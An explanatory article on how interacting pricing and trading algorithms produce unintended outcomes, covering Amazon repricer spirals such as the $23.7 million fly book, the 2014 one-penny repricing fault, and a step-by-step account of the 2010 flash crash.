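# Emergent outcomes from interacting trading and pricing algorithms

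## Markets where programs set the prices

Computer programs set many of the prices that shoppers and tenants pay, and they place a large share of the orders on financial exchanges. A pricing algorithm sets or recommends prices from data, such as what rivals charge or how fast an item sells. A trading algorithm decides when to buy or sell, and how much. Both kinds often act on numbers that other programs have just produced. For example, a shop's software may respond to a rival's price, which the rival's software set a few minutes earlier in response to the shop's own price. These loops usually settle down unnoticed, but occasionally they end in a crash, an absurd price, or a price that stays high without any agreement among the sellers.

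Working out which of these results were accidents takes some vocabulary from financial exchanges and online shops.

### Order books, market makers and liquidity

More than half of financial markets use an order book, according to *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). An order book is the list of all offers to buy or sell an asset that have not yet been matched. Each offer, or limit order, specifies a quantity and the worst price its owner will accept. In their example, the highest offer to buy (the bid) is $1.50 and the lowest offer to sell (the ask) is $1.53. The three-cent difference is the spread. A trader who does not want to wait can send a market order, which trades at once against the best offers in the book.

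Suppose somebody sells four lots this way. The book has bids for two lots at $1.50, one at $1.49 and more at $1.48, so the seller gets $1.50 for the first two, $1.49 for the third and $1.48 for the last. The sale alone has lowered the best bid to $1.48 and widened the spread to five cents, without any news about the asset.

How far a sale moves the price depends on liquidity, which is how much traders can buy or sell at once without moving the price much. With buyers for 400 lots waiting at $1.50, a sale of four would have left the best bid unchanged. Even a widely traded share can have a thin order book. In a snapshot of Microsoft's book in *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010), a trader wants to buy 2,000 shares at up to $24.08, but only 1,700 are for sale, spread over three prices. Gould and colleagues, following the economist Albert Kyle, distinguish tightness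 (the cost of buying and promptly selling back), depth (the size of order needed to shift the price) and resiliency (how quickly the price recovers afterwards). A tight market, with a spread of a cent, can still have very little depth. Depth can also disappear quickly, because traders may cancel their waiting orders.

Much of the liquidity in a market comes from market makers, traders who post offers to buy and to sell at the same time. A market maker who bids $1.50 and asks $1.53 earns three cents whenever one customer sells to it and another buys from it. The three cents compensate it for the risk that the price will fall while it is holding stock, or that the customer knows something it does not. Some market makers have a formal duty to buy when sellers outnumber buyers. Others have no such duty and can stop posting offers when it is no longer profitable. Many of these are high-frequency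 traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and hold positions only briefly. They can absorb a burst of selling for only a short while before they want to sell too.

### Futures and execution algorithms

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a later date for a price fixed now. If a farmer and a miller agree in June on $6 a bushel for wheat in December, and wheat then costs $5, the contract leaves the farmer a dollar a bushel better off and the miller a dollar worse off. Many contracts settle in cash, so traders can also write them on things that can't be delivered. The E-Mini is one of these contracts. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes it as a bet on the future performance of the stocks in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A fund that owns shares can sell E-Minis as insurance against a fall, because it would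 gain on the contracts roughly what it lost on the shares.

A large fund that wants to sell tens of thousands of contracts in an afternoon can use an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones and sends them to market by a rule. A single market order of that size would use up the bids near the current price and fill the rest at lower and lower prices. The rule may take account of price, time or trading volume. The seller at the centre of the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, chose a rule based on volume. Its program aimed to keep sales at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time, according to MarketWatch's summary of the regulators' findings, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

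Under such a rule, if the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells about 900 in the next. If volume doubles, so do its sales. This is partly sensible, because a busy market can usually absorb more. But the rule doesn't distinguish between volume from new buyers and volume from other programs reselling what they have just bought.

### Repricers

In online shops, the corresponding tool is the repricer, a pricing algorithm that sets a seller's price by a rule based on rivals' listed prices. Amazon gives its professional sellers one for free. The seller picks a rule, such as matching or beating the lowest price, and sets a minimum and a maximum price. Other companies sell more elaborate repricers. Sellers are usually competing for what Amazon sellers call the Buy Box, the one offer that the platform puts in front of the shopper, and a low price helps to win it.

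A seller might set a repricing program to list one cent below the cheapest rival, but never below $8. If the rival is a person who charges $12 and rarely looks at the listing, the program sets the price at $11.99 and stops. If the rival uses the same rule, it responds with $11.98, the first seller's program goes to $11.97, and after about 400 price changes both sellers are at about $8. Companies that sell repricers call this a price war or a race to the bottom, and they also sell remedies for it. Alpha Repricer, for example, offers a "yo-yo" setting that raises the price again once it reaches the minimum.

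*Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) points out that simple rules of this sort remain far more common in online retail than programs that learn. It also cites a European Commission finding from 2017 that most online firms tracked their competitors' prices and that two-thirds of those firms used pricing software to do so. Other products, such as the rent-setting software of the American company RealPage, calculate prices from large outside datasets, often for a single industry.

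### Competitive and supracompetitive prices

Whether a price is "too high" depends on what it is compared with. Hillenbrand and colleagues built an experimental market simple enough to define the term. Two sellers offer the same good, which costs them nothing to make, and each picks a whole-number price from 2 to 10. Each round, one customer buys from the cheaper seller, and a coin toss decides ties.

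If both sellers charge 10, each gets the customer half the time and expects to earn 5 a round. A seller who drops to 9 gets the customer for certain and earns 9. More generally, at a shared price p each seller expects p/2, while undercutting by one earns p − 1, which is more than p/2 whenever p is above 2. When both charge 2, neither can go lower, and a seller who goes higher sells nothing. This is the competitive price, which economists also call the one-shot Nash price: no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round. Each seller earns 1 a round on average.

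The monopoly price is what a single owner of both shops would charge. Here it is 10, which gives a joint profit of 10, or 5 per shop. Any price above 2, whether 3 or 10, is supracompetitive, and the customer pays the difference.

The example differs from real markets in two ways. The customer in the experiment always buys, so the monopoly price is the ceiling. In a real market, some customers stop buying as the price rises, so a monopolist stops raising it when the lost sales would cost more than the higher margin brings in. The experimenters also know the competitive price because they wrote the rules, while an economist who studies petrol or rents has to estimate it from costs and demand. If the estimate is too low, an ordinary price will look supracompetitive.

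The term "supracompetitive" describes only the level of a price and does not imply wrongdoing. Sellers may have agreed on the price, which is explicit collusion, or colluded tacitly, with each keeping its price high because it expects to be punished for undercutting. The price may also have another cause.

### Three questions about an emergent outcome

Gould and colleagues describe the order book as a complex system, one in which "complicated global phenomena emerge" from the local dealings of many different traders. Applied to programs, the idea needs a narrower definition. An emergent outcome is a result of programs responding to one another that nobody wrote any of them to produce. Three questions test whether an event fits:

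- Was each program reasonable, judged alone?
- Would the outcome have failed to occur without the interaction?
- Did anyone aim at it?

An event is emergent if the answers are yes, yes and no. Stop-loss orders can produce such an event. A stop-loss order is a standing instruction to sell if the price falls to a set level, and many careful investors use one. If the earlier order book, with its best bid of $1.50, also has one investor with a stop at $1.49 and another with a stop at $1.46, the sale of four lots pushes the best bid to $1.48 and triggers the first stop. The selling from that stop uses up the next few bids and may push the price to $1.46, which triggers the second. Each instruction was prudent, no single one would have caused the slide, and none of the investors wanted it. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, describes such cascades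 in its *Futures Glossary* and warns that they can lead to a very large price move if no safety mechanism stops them.

In the first question, "reasonable" has to mean reasonable under the conditions that the program's owner could expect, and people can disagree about what those are. A sell program that ignores the price may be harmless on a calm day but reckless on a volatile one. Programs that are each sensible can also still produce a bad result together. On the day of the flash crash, many firms had systems that automatically stopped trading after a sharp price move so that a person could check what was happening. The regulators concluded, in the summary that MarketWatch printed, that one firm pausing hardly affects the market, but that a liquidity crisis can develop if many withdraw at the same time.

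Answering the second question requires comparing what happened with something that did not happen. This comparison is easy with repricers. The one-cent undercutter stops at $11.99 against a fixed price but falls to $8 against a copy of itself, so the interaction causes the fall to $8. Hillenbrand and colleagues could replay any participant's rule against any other's in their experiment. But nobody can rerun an afternoon on a stock exchange, so investigators have to argue from records or simulations.

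The third question causes the most trouble, because asking only what the programs' owners intended would miss the aims that other people may have had. Hillenbrand and colleagues had 966 online participants, matched in pairs, design repricing rules that then competed for 50 rounds at a time. Some participants saw only a dashboard. Adding a short warning about price wars, modelled on the advice that repricer companies publish, was enough to raise average prices significantly. Prices rose most where the dashboard had a button for adopting a recommended strategy, which was to start at 10 and then copy the rival's last price. The participants were not professional sellers, and prices were above 2 even without any prompting. Still, the participants in a pair had made no agreement with each other, and whoever wrote the text beside the button wanted high prices. Commercial suppliers of repricing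 programs can want the same, since profitable clients keep their subscriptions, and so can a platform that takes a commission on every sale.

The questions also separate emergent outcomes from three things that resemble them. One is a bug in a single program, which fails the first question. If a misplaced decimal point makes a repricer list a $20 item at 20 cents, the price is wrong whatever the rivals do. Their repricers may follow it down, however, in which case the bug sets off an emergent outcome.

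Manipulation fails the third condition. The CFTC's glossary, a plain-language guide and not a statement of law, defines it as a "planned" operation or practice that causes or maintains an artificial price. One of its examples is a trader who buys or sells heavily in the closing minutes of a contract to benefit a larger bet that depends on the closing price. A manipulator can also use other people's programs. Someone who guesses that there are stop-loss orders at $1.49 might sell four lots to trigger them. The resulting cascade would look the same in the trading record as the unintended one.

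A conspiracy carried out through software also fails the third question. If two sellers agree to charge 10 and set their repricers to match each other, the programs carry out a decision the sellers had already made. Here too, prices alone may not reveal the agreement, because two strangers who had each chosen a matching rule could produce an identical price series. The two cases differ in what the sellers said to each other and what they knew.

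The famous cases differ in whether anyone intended the outcome. Probably nobody wanted two booksellers' programs to price a book at $23.7 million. After the flash crash, the CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit", which is a weaker claim than that nobody meant any harm, and the regulators' staff said at the time that they would keep looking for abusive or manipulative conduct. Learning algorithms that settle on high prices are instructed to maximise profit, but that doesn't show how much their owners foresaw. In the lawsuits over RealPage, the plaintiffs argued that the purpose of the shared software was to raise rents. The claim that nobody designed an outcome is therefore about people as much as programs, and it needs its own evidence in each case.

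## Two bookselling bots and a $23.7 million price

In April 2011, a researcher in biologist Michael Eisen's lab looked on Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's out-of-print 1992 book on developmental biology. Fifteen used copies were on sale, the cheapest at $35.54. Two sellers each offered a new copy, profnath for $1,730,045.91 and bordeebook for $2,198,177.95, according to Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011).

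Eisen told the story on his blog, in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). He first thought the prices were a student's joke, but both sellers had thousands of customer ratings. The next day both prices had risen to nearly $2.8 million, less than $5,000 apart. By that evening bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57, which was 1.270589 times profnath's price, the same ratio as on the first day.

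Eisen kept reloading the page until he had worked out both rules. Once a day, profnath's price changed to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's changed to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. A CNN report, which January Magazine quoted in *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), dates his observations to 8–18 April. On 18 April bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, again about 1.27 times profnath's.

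### Why a seller might choose each rule

Eisen could only guess at the sellers' reasons. He supposed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor, like a seller charging $9.98 against $10. Bordeebook's rule was stranger, because shoppers could see both prices and had little reason to choose the more expensive copy. Some might have paid extra for a seller with a long record of good ratings, but Eisen preferred the explanation that bordeebook had no copy and had listed the book because someone else was selling one. If an order came in, bordeebook would have to buy that copy and send it on, so its price had to cover the purchase and leave a margin.

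Dan Gregory's *The Genetics of Book Price Design* (2011) makes the first of these explanations a little more plausible. Gregory, a rare-book dealer, describes sellers who deliberately price above everyone else to suggest a better copy or a better class of bookseller, and writes that this can work. He wrote as an observer, since his own firm priced its books by hand.

### Loop gain

Suppose bordeebook's price is b. Profnath's program responds with 0.9983b, and bordeebook's program then responds with 1.270589 × 0.9983b, which is about 1.268b. The loop gain, 1.268, is the factor by which one round of responses, one from each program, multiplies a price. After n rounds, bordeebook's price is b × 1.268ⁿ. The price grows geometrically, by about 27% a day, and doubles about every three days.

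The formula fits Eisen's record closely. Ten daily rounds, from 8 to 18 April, multiply $2,198,177.95 by 10.78, which gives $23.7 million. Starting from the reset price of $134.97, the price would take about 51 daily rounds under the same two rules to return to its peak. If the original climb began at a similar price and continued at the same rate, it had been going on for about 41 days before anyone in Eisen's laboratory saw it.

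Neither multiplier looks alarming alone, but the direction of prices depends on their product, the loop's gain. Prices grow without limit if the gain is above 1, stay constant if it is exactly 1, and shrink if it is below 1, so the loop is stable only in the last case. Because bordeebook marked up by 27%, profnath would have had to undercut by more than 21% to stop the rise. It undercut by only 0.17%, so almost any markup by bordeebook would have made prices rise.

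A stable loop can also settle at a sensible price if one of the rules contains a fixed sum. Suppose one seller always charges 10% less than a reseller, who charges that seller's price plus $5. The gain is 0.9, and the prices end up at $45 and $50 wherever they start, because each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap. If the reseller added 20% as well as the $5, the gain would be 1.08 and prices would never settle.

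When both sellers undercut by a percentage, both multipliers are below 1, so the gain is too. Two copies of profnath's rule would halve the price about every 204 rounds, while two sellers who each cut by 10% would halve it in a little over three. Rules that undercut by a fixed amount, like the one-cent rule described earlier, lower the price in equal steps instead.

Used-book prices usually fall. Gregory writes that most book prices "take a rapid race to the bottom", often to a penny, when the seller makes its small profit on the shipping charge. Prices spiral upwards only if one seller aims to price above its rival and the programs take no cheaper offer into account. The used copies at $35.54 evidently did not affect the programs' prices. But if a third seller had listed a new copy at a fixed $50, and profnath's program had undercut the cheapest new copy, profnath's price would have stayed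 just under $50 and bordeebook's at about $63.

### Floors and ceilings

A maximum price stops the climb without changing the gain. If profnath had set a ceiling of $200, its program would have stopped there and bordeebook's would have stopped at about $254, so one seller's ceiling is enough to limit both prices. Floors work the same way in a price war. If one undercutter has a minimum of $8 and the other a minimum of $10, the second stops at $10 and the first settles just below it.

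Each limit works in only one direction, so a floor would not have stopped the fly book's price from rising. Prices also stop at the limit, which may be far from what the item is worth. A $5,000 ceiling would have prevented the headlines, but nobody would have bought the book at that price.

Resetting the price by hand is a weaker remedy, because it leaves both multipliers in place. Four days after the reset, Kent Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found that the price had risen again to $237.19. If both sellers had still been repricing daily, bordeebook's price would have reached about $349, so their schedule had probably changed. By 26 April profnath had dropped out, according to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011). Bordeebook was then asking $956.98 for a used copy, while another seller had one in better condition for $197.67.

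In the autumn of 2013, Amazon introduced price alerts, which EcommerceBytes described in *Amazon Feature Helps Avoid Costly Pricing Errors* (2014). If a price looked far too low or too high, Amazon deactivated the listing until the seller corrected the price or confirmed it by setting a minimum and a maximum. Sellers could switch off either check, and EcommerceBytes expected some to keep only the check for low prices.

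### The one-penny fault of December 2014

On Friday 12 December 2014, between 7 and 8 p.m., the prices of thousands of items on Amazon's British site fell to as little as a penny. The sellers all used RepricerExpress, repricing software from a small company in Derry, Northern Ireland. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) blamed "a self-reinforcing loop", which would make this a downward version of the fly book's price spiral. But Fortune gave no source for this, and most of the evidence points to a fault in the RepricerExpress software.

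That evening the company told its clients by email that it had asked Amazon to acknowledge "that this is an issue with our software", as Channel 4 News reported in *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014). Its chief executive, Brendan Doherty, said the problem had caused the software to send incorrect prices to Amazon, according to EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch*, which also reports that clients of Feedvisor, a competing repricing company, were not affected.

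The sellers' own price limits are stronger evidence of a malfunction. RepricerExpress let its clients set minimum and maximum prices, according to The Irish Times' *Derry firm apologises for role in accidental Amazon price cut*. A price war between working programs would have stopped at those minimums, but the safeguard somehow failed, as Practical Ecommerce noted in *The end of automated Amazon repricing?*. The speed is also hard to explain by ordinary undercutting. A £12.99 board game would need 1,298 one-penny cuts to reach a penny, and these listings got there within the hour.

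Still, RepricerExpress had not named the cause by that Sunday. Once the minimum prices had failed, its clients' listings might have undercut one another and caused part of the drop. The interaction would then be a result of the fault, and the fault would still need explaining.

A better-documented failure shows that a single program can produce what looks just like a price war. In April 2018, clients of another service, Informed Repricer, noticed that their prices kept falling even when they already held the Buy Box. The company's post-mortem, which Pingoru reproduces in *Pricing errors for listings that have the Buy Box* (2018), traced this to a small change meant to improve performance. The change left the client's seller ID blank, so the program could not detect that the client held the Buy Box and kept cutting the price to win it. The fault affected about 200 users, but here each price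 stopped at the seller's minimum. The company then added another check at the last step before a price goes to the marketplace.

A price floor inside the repricer can also fail because of bad data from outside. In an undated thread on Amazon's British seller forum, *Amazon price bug my fba items selling for 70% cheaper*, sellers reported that Amazon's data feed had started to show a £4.49 shipping charge on items with free delivery. Their repricers, from more than one company, took £4.49 off the price to compensate. In a second thread, *Anyone else have lots and lots of orders last night*, one seller recommended entering the same minimum in Amazon's own settings, so that the listing would go inactive if the price fell below it, and said this had worked in a test. These are only sellers' accounts, but the advice makes sense because a second floor helps most when it does not depend on the program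 it checks.

Amazon had announced stricter price checks the week before the penny fault. From 14 January 2015, sellers could no longer opt out of all the checks at once, as RepricerExpress explained in *Additional Safety Measures to Avoid Amazon Pricing Errors*. If a seller set no price limits for a product, Amazon would apply default limits that drew on the product's past prices.

### Accident or fault

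The fly book meets the three conditions for an emergent outcome, with one reservation about the first, that each program was reasonable judged alone. Both rules are sensible against a rival whose price stays fixed. But Eisen complained that neither program had a built-in "sanity check", and sellers who knew how common repricers were could have foreseen that a rival's price might move in response to their own. The second condition holds because the spiral depended on the interaction. Against a fixed price of $100, profnath's program would have set its price at $99.83 and stopped. The third also appears to hold, since there is no sign that anyone aimed at $23.7 million, and it is hard to see what either seller could have gained from it.

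The penny fault fails at the first question. A repricer that sends prices below its clients' minimums is broken whatever the other sellers do.

Ordinary price wars can be harder to classify because someone may be manipulating them. Eisen and his friends soon began thinking about how to exploit sellers whose prices they could predict to five digits. According to a reader's comment on the trade site ChannelX (2014), a man told a radio programme that he already did something similar. He lowered his own prices so that rivals' repricers would follow, waited for the rivals to sell out at poor margins, and then raised his prices again. The story is second-hand, but the method is simple, and a well-chosen minimum price would largely protect a seller from it.

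### Why one mistake was funny and the other ruinous

Nobody had to pay the inflated price for the fly book, because cheap used copies were listed on the same page. The price was also so absurd that the first person known to have looked at it could tell something was wrong. The bots repriced only once a day, which left weeks for someone to step in, and when profnath's price finally dropped, bordeebook's dropped with it. As far as Eisen's account shows, no one had bought a copy at the inflated price, so there were no sales to reverse.

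Unlike a price of $23.7 million, a price of one penny attracts buyers. Martin Le Corre, who sold toys and games, told The Guardian in *Amazon sellers hit by nightmare before Christmas as glitch cuts prices* that he learned of the fault when a competitor phoned him, and that he had 1,600 orders by the end of the hour. Amazon said that it had cancelled the vast majority of the orders, and sellers who packed their own parcels could choose not to send them. Sellers who kept their stock in Amazon's warehouses could not hold orders back, because they went out automatically. More than £30,000 worth of Le Corre's stock was already marked as dispatched when he took his shop offline. Another seller called Amazon to stop an order for 59 mobile phones at a penny each, but the warehouse marked it as dispatched 24 hours later. RepricerExpress had restored most of the prices by early Saturday, but sellers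 were still reporting penny shipments on Monday afternoon, according to a later Guardian article that Manchester Digital reprinted as *Amazon sellers face financial uncertainty after 1p automated pricing glitch*.

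## The 2010 flash crash, step by step

On Thursday 6 May 2010, American share indexes were already down about 4% for the day when they fell by another 5% or 6% in a few minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The staffs of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American share markets, published the main account of that afternoon, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), on 30 September. Its account of the futures market draws partly on an early version of *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), a study by economists with access to the CFTC's trading records, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. The causes of the crash are more controversial than the sequence of events. The exchange where the futures trade disputed the emphasis on one large order, and US prosecutors later charged a British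 trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash.

### A large order in a thin market

Worries about Greek government debt had unsettled traders since the morning. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had lost about 2.5%. The VIX, which measures how much movement traders expect in share prices, had risen by 22.5% since the opening. Liquidity had also shrunk. Offers to buy in the order book for the E-Mini, the futures contract on the S&P 500, had fallen from nearly $6 billion early in the day to $2.65 billion.

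At 2:32 p.m. a mutual-fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The order was about one and a half times the size of all the buy orders that SEC and CFTC staff counted in the book. New buy orders arrive all the time, so the sale was possible, but it depended on buyers who had not yet placed orders.

The regulators did not name the seller, but Reuters had identified it in May as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. The firm would not confirm this. It did say that it had sold 75,000 E-Minis that day because its managers feared that the European debt crisis would spread to the United States and wanted to reduce their exposure quickly.

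A large seller can ask a broker to find buyers privately, enter orders manually or use an execution algorithm. This seller chose the algorithm described earlier, which was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume regardless of price or time. The CFTC and SEC staffs found only two single-day sell programs of this size or larger in the preceding twelve months, one of them by the same firm. That time it combined manual orders with several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes for the whole order on 6 May.

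CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, responded to the report by saying that the order was only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-Minis traded that day, and less than 9% of the volume while it ran. The second figure is a weak defence because the rule guarantees it. If a program sells 9% of the last minute's volume, its sales will always be a small share of volume, however fast it sells. When volume is rising, that share will stay below 9% because the target is based on the quieter minute before.

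### More volume, fewer buyers

High-frequency traders and other short-term traders were probably the first buyers, along with some longer-term investors. By about 2:41 the high-frequency traders had accumulated about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they normally hold. Over the next four minutes they sold about 2,000 of them aggressively, accepting existing bids instead of posting offers and waiting for buyers. They also traded nearly 140,000 contracts in those minutes, a third of the market's volume. The E-Mini's price fell by about 3%.

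The program that was selling for the fund responded to the higher volume by selling faster. The earlier example, in which 10,000 contracts trade in one minute and the program sells 900 in the next, shows the problem. Little changes as long as investors who mean to keep their contracts buy all 900. But suppose these investors become cautious and buy only 500. High-frequency traders buy the other 400, don't want to hold them, and sell them on to one another. If each of the 400 changes hands another 20 times within the minute, the extra 8,000 trades bring the volume to 18,000. The program's next target is 9% of 18,000, or 1,620 contracts. Its sales have risen by 80%, although the number of contracts investors want to keep has fallen by almost half.

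In the example, each unwanted contract changes hands 20 times, so the program sells another 1.8 contracts (9% of 20) a minute later. If each contract changes hands more than about 11 times, the loop gain, the multiplier that drove up the price of the fly book, is greater than 1, and the program keeps selling faster until its order runs out or buyers return.

Reselling of this kind was especially heavy in the final seconds of the fall. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but their combined holdings changed by only about 200. Kirilenko and colleagues call this the "hot potato" effect. Under the 9% rule, those 27,000 contracts alone would have added more than 2,400 contracts to the program's target for the following minute. By 2:45:28, the entire book held offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than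 1% of the depth at the start of the day. The price had dropped another 1.7% in 15 seconds, to a low of 1,056 index points.

The economists estimate that total trading during the episode, from 2:32 to 3:08, was 14 times the size of the fund's order. That ratio includes much trading unrelated to the fund, so it doesn't show how often a typical contract changed hands. But it fits their explanation of how a market absorbs a large sale. Some traders hold positions for seconds and others for hours or days, and contracts pass between them until they reach someone who will keep them.

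### Five seconds without trading

At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The exchange had designed this safeguard, called Stop Logic, to interrupt cascades of stop-loss orders. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain how it works in the 2017 version of their study, also titled *The Flash Crash*. The halt begins if executing the waiting stop orders would push the price outside a set range. For the E-Mini, that range was six index points in either direction, a little over half a percent. During the pause, traders can enter, change and cancel orders but cannot trade. The exchange then reopens the market with an auction that sets a single starting price, as it does every morning.

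Trading resumed at 2:45:33 and the price soon began to rise. The E-Mini had fallen 5.1% in the 13 minutes before the halt, and it gained 6.4% in the next 23 minutes. By 3:08 it was almost back to where it had been at 2:32.

The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. Before the halt, while the market was collapsing, it had sold about 35,000 contracts at an average of some 2,600 a minute. Following the same rule, it sold the remaining 40,000 in less than six minutes, at more than 7,000 a minute, while the price was rising fast.

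During the fall, according to Kirilenko and colleagues, investors who were building up or running down a position sold 83,599 contracts net, while investors of the same kind bought only 49,665. During the recovery, the sellers sold even more, 110,177 net, but the buyers took 110,369. Heavy selling alone therefore does not explain the direction of the price, because before 2:45:28 too few people were willing to buy and hold.

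The five-second pause probably helped bring buyers back. The CFTC and SEC staffs observed that selling pressure eased and interest in buying grew during it. A pause also gives slower traders time to enter bids before faster ones can trade against them, and an auction matches all of these orders at one price. But the market had fallen 5% in the previous 15 minutes, which might have attracted buyers anyway, and we can't separate the two effects using a single halt.

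### How the fall reached individual shares

The fall had already spread from futures to shares through arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. If a futures contract trades at $54,500 while the corresponding shares cost $55,000, an arbitrageur can buy the contract, sell the shares and keep roughly $500 when the two prices meet again. These trades hold up the futures price and push down the share price. Many arbitrageurs sold SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and trades like a share. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports, from the staffs' findings, that SPY and the E-Mini each lost about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44.

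The trading records give a rough idea of how much selling moved to the stock market in this way. During the 13-minute fall, longer-term sellers of E-Minis outsold longer-term buyers by about 34,000 contracts. Over the same period, a mixed group that Kirilenko and colleagues call Opportunistic Traders, which includes arbitrageurs, added about 31,400 contracts to its holdings. If the group had offset all of these by selling shares, it would have passed about $1.7 billion of selling on to the stock market. This is an upper estimate of the selling its purchases could have passed on, because the records do not show how many shares it sold.

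A second crisis began in the stock market at about 2:45, just as futures prices were starting to recover. The automatic pauses mentioned earlier had stopped trading at many of the firms that supplied bids and offers for shares, and their staff had to decide whether it was safe to resume. They told the CFTC and SEC that they had wondered whether their price data were wrong and whether their computers could cope with the volume. Because so many securities were falling at once, some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

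They also worried that the exchanges might later cancel trades, which made buying at an absurdly low price less attractive than it looked. A firm that buys a share at $10 and immediately sells a related fund as a hedge takes little risk. But if the exchange then cancels only the purchase, the firm is left with the sale, and loses money if the fund's price has since risen.

Some firms returned with wider spreads, some offered to trade in smaller amounts, and a significant number withdrew altogether. A few went back to trading by hand and concentrated on a handful of shares. At the same time, more orders were arriving. Wholesale dealers, who normally fill many small investors' orders from their own holdings, began sending most of them to the public exchanges. Falling prices also triggered small investors' stop-loss orders.

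Market makers in shares had to keep both a bid and an offer in the book at all times. One that did not want to trade could meet this requirement with a stub quote, a placeholder so far from the market price that nobody was supposed to accept it, such as a bid of one cent or an offer of $100,000. Stub quotes did no harm until market orders used up the better-priced bids or offers ahead of them. Suppose a share has bids for 300 at $40 and 200 at $39.90, and behind them only a stub quote at one cent. An investor who sends a market order to sell 1,000 shares gets about $40 each for the first 500 and a total of $5 for the other 500.

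Some trades took place at a penny and others at $100,000, but they were a small part of the day's trading. About 2 billion shares changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00, and more than 98% of them traded within 10% of their 2:40 price. Even so, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 level. Many of these came from small investors' orders. By 3:08 most shares were back at ordinary prices.

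After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, agreed to cancel every trade priced at least 60% away from the stock's 2:40 price. The cutoff was arbitrary. If a stock was at $40 at 2:40, an investor who then sold a share for $15 got it back, but one who sold for $17 did not.

### What the trading accounts show

Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. To test this for the futures market, Kirilenko and colleagues examined whether these traders behaved differently on the day of the crash. They had a record of every regular trade in the main E-Mini contract from 3 to 6 May, including the buyer's and seller's accounts, the price, the quantity and which of the two had taken the other's waiting order.

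E-Mini traders carry no official labels, so the economists classified accounts by how they traded. Intermediaries buy and sell all day without building up a position, and an account had to pass three tests to count as one. It had to trade at least 10 contracts on one of the three days before the crash. Its net position at the end of the day, averaged over those days, could not exceed 5% of its trading. An account that bought 55 contracts and sold 45 each day would fail, because its net position would be 10% of its trading. The third test set a similar limit on how much its position varied from minute to minute. The economists classified the 16 busiest intermediaries as High Frequency Traders and stopped there because the seventeenth was much less active.

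| Group | How the economists identified it | Accounts on 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| High Frequency Traders | The 16 busiest intermediaries | 16 |
| Market Makers | All other intermediaries | 179 |
| Fundamental Buyers | Net purchases of at least 15% of their own trading that day | 1,263 |
| Fundamental Sellers | Net sales of at least 15% of their own trading that day | 1,276 |
| Small Traders | Fewer than 10 contracts that day | 6,880 |
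| Opportunistic Traders | Everyone else | 5,808 |

The intermediaries kept that classification on 6 May however they traded that day. If it had required them to keep their net positions close to zero on 6 May, the group would by definition have held small positions during the crash.

On all four days, the High Frequency Traders' combined position stayed within about 4,000 contracts of zero. In Kirilenko and colleagues' published figures, the Market Makers' combined position never exceeded 1,500. These positions were small compared with the 75,000-contract sell order, so neither group could absorb much of the selling, and neither went beyond its usual range when prices fell.

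The economists then examined how each group's holdings changed from second to second as the price moved. On 3–5 May, High Frequency Traders bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one tick, a quarter of an index point, than in a second when it stood still. The slower Market Makers traded against the price move, as market makers traditionally do, and sold about 14. When the economists allowed these relationships to differ during the fall on 6 May, they found that the Market Makers' behaviour changed, but they found no significant change for the High Frequency Traders, apart from a single coefficient in the 2014 version.

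If this is right, the high-frequency programs could make the fall worse without malfunctioning or receiving special instructions. They resold what they had just bought, as they had done all week, but on the earlier days they could usually find a buyer.

However, the test detected no change only in the link between price movements and High Frequency Traders' holdings, and it could have missed a real change because the fall lasted just 808 seconds. Other measures did change. High Frequency Traders' share of all trading dropped from 34% on the previous days to 29%, and the 2014 version by Kirilenko and colleagues reports that hot-potato trading was far above its level earlier in the week.

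The 2014 version also proposes how ordinary high-frequency trading could make a market fragile. Suppose bids for only 100 contracts remain at 1,000 points. Fast traders sell into all of them and immediately post new bids one tick lower, at 999.75. If the selling continues, they buy the contracts back at that price and make a total of $1,250. If it stops, they can usually buy them back at the price they sold at. On a calm day, this makes a price change happen a few milliseconds sooner. In a falling market, it uses up the bids at each price sooner, and slower market makers end up buying just before another drop, which gives them a reason to post fewer bids or leave the market.

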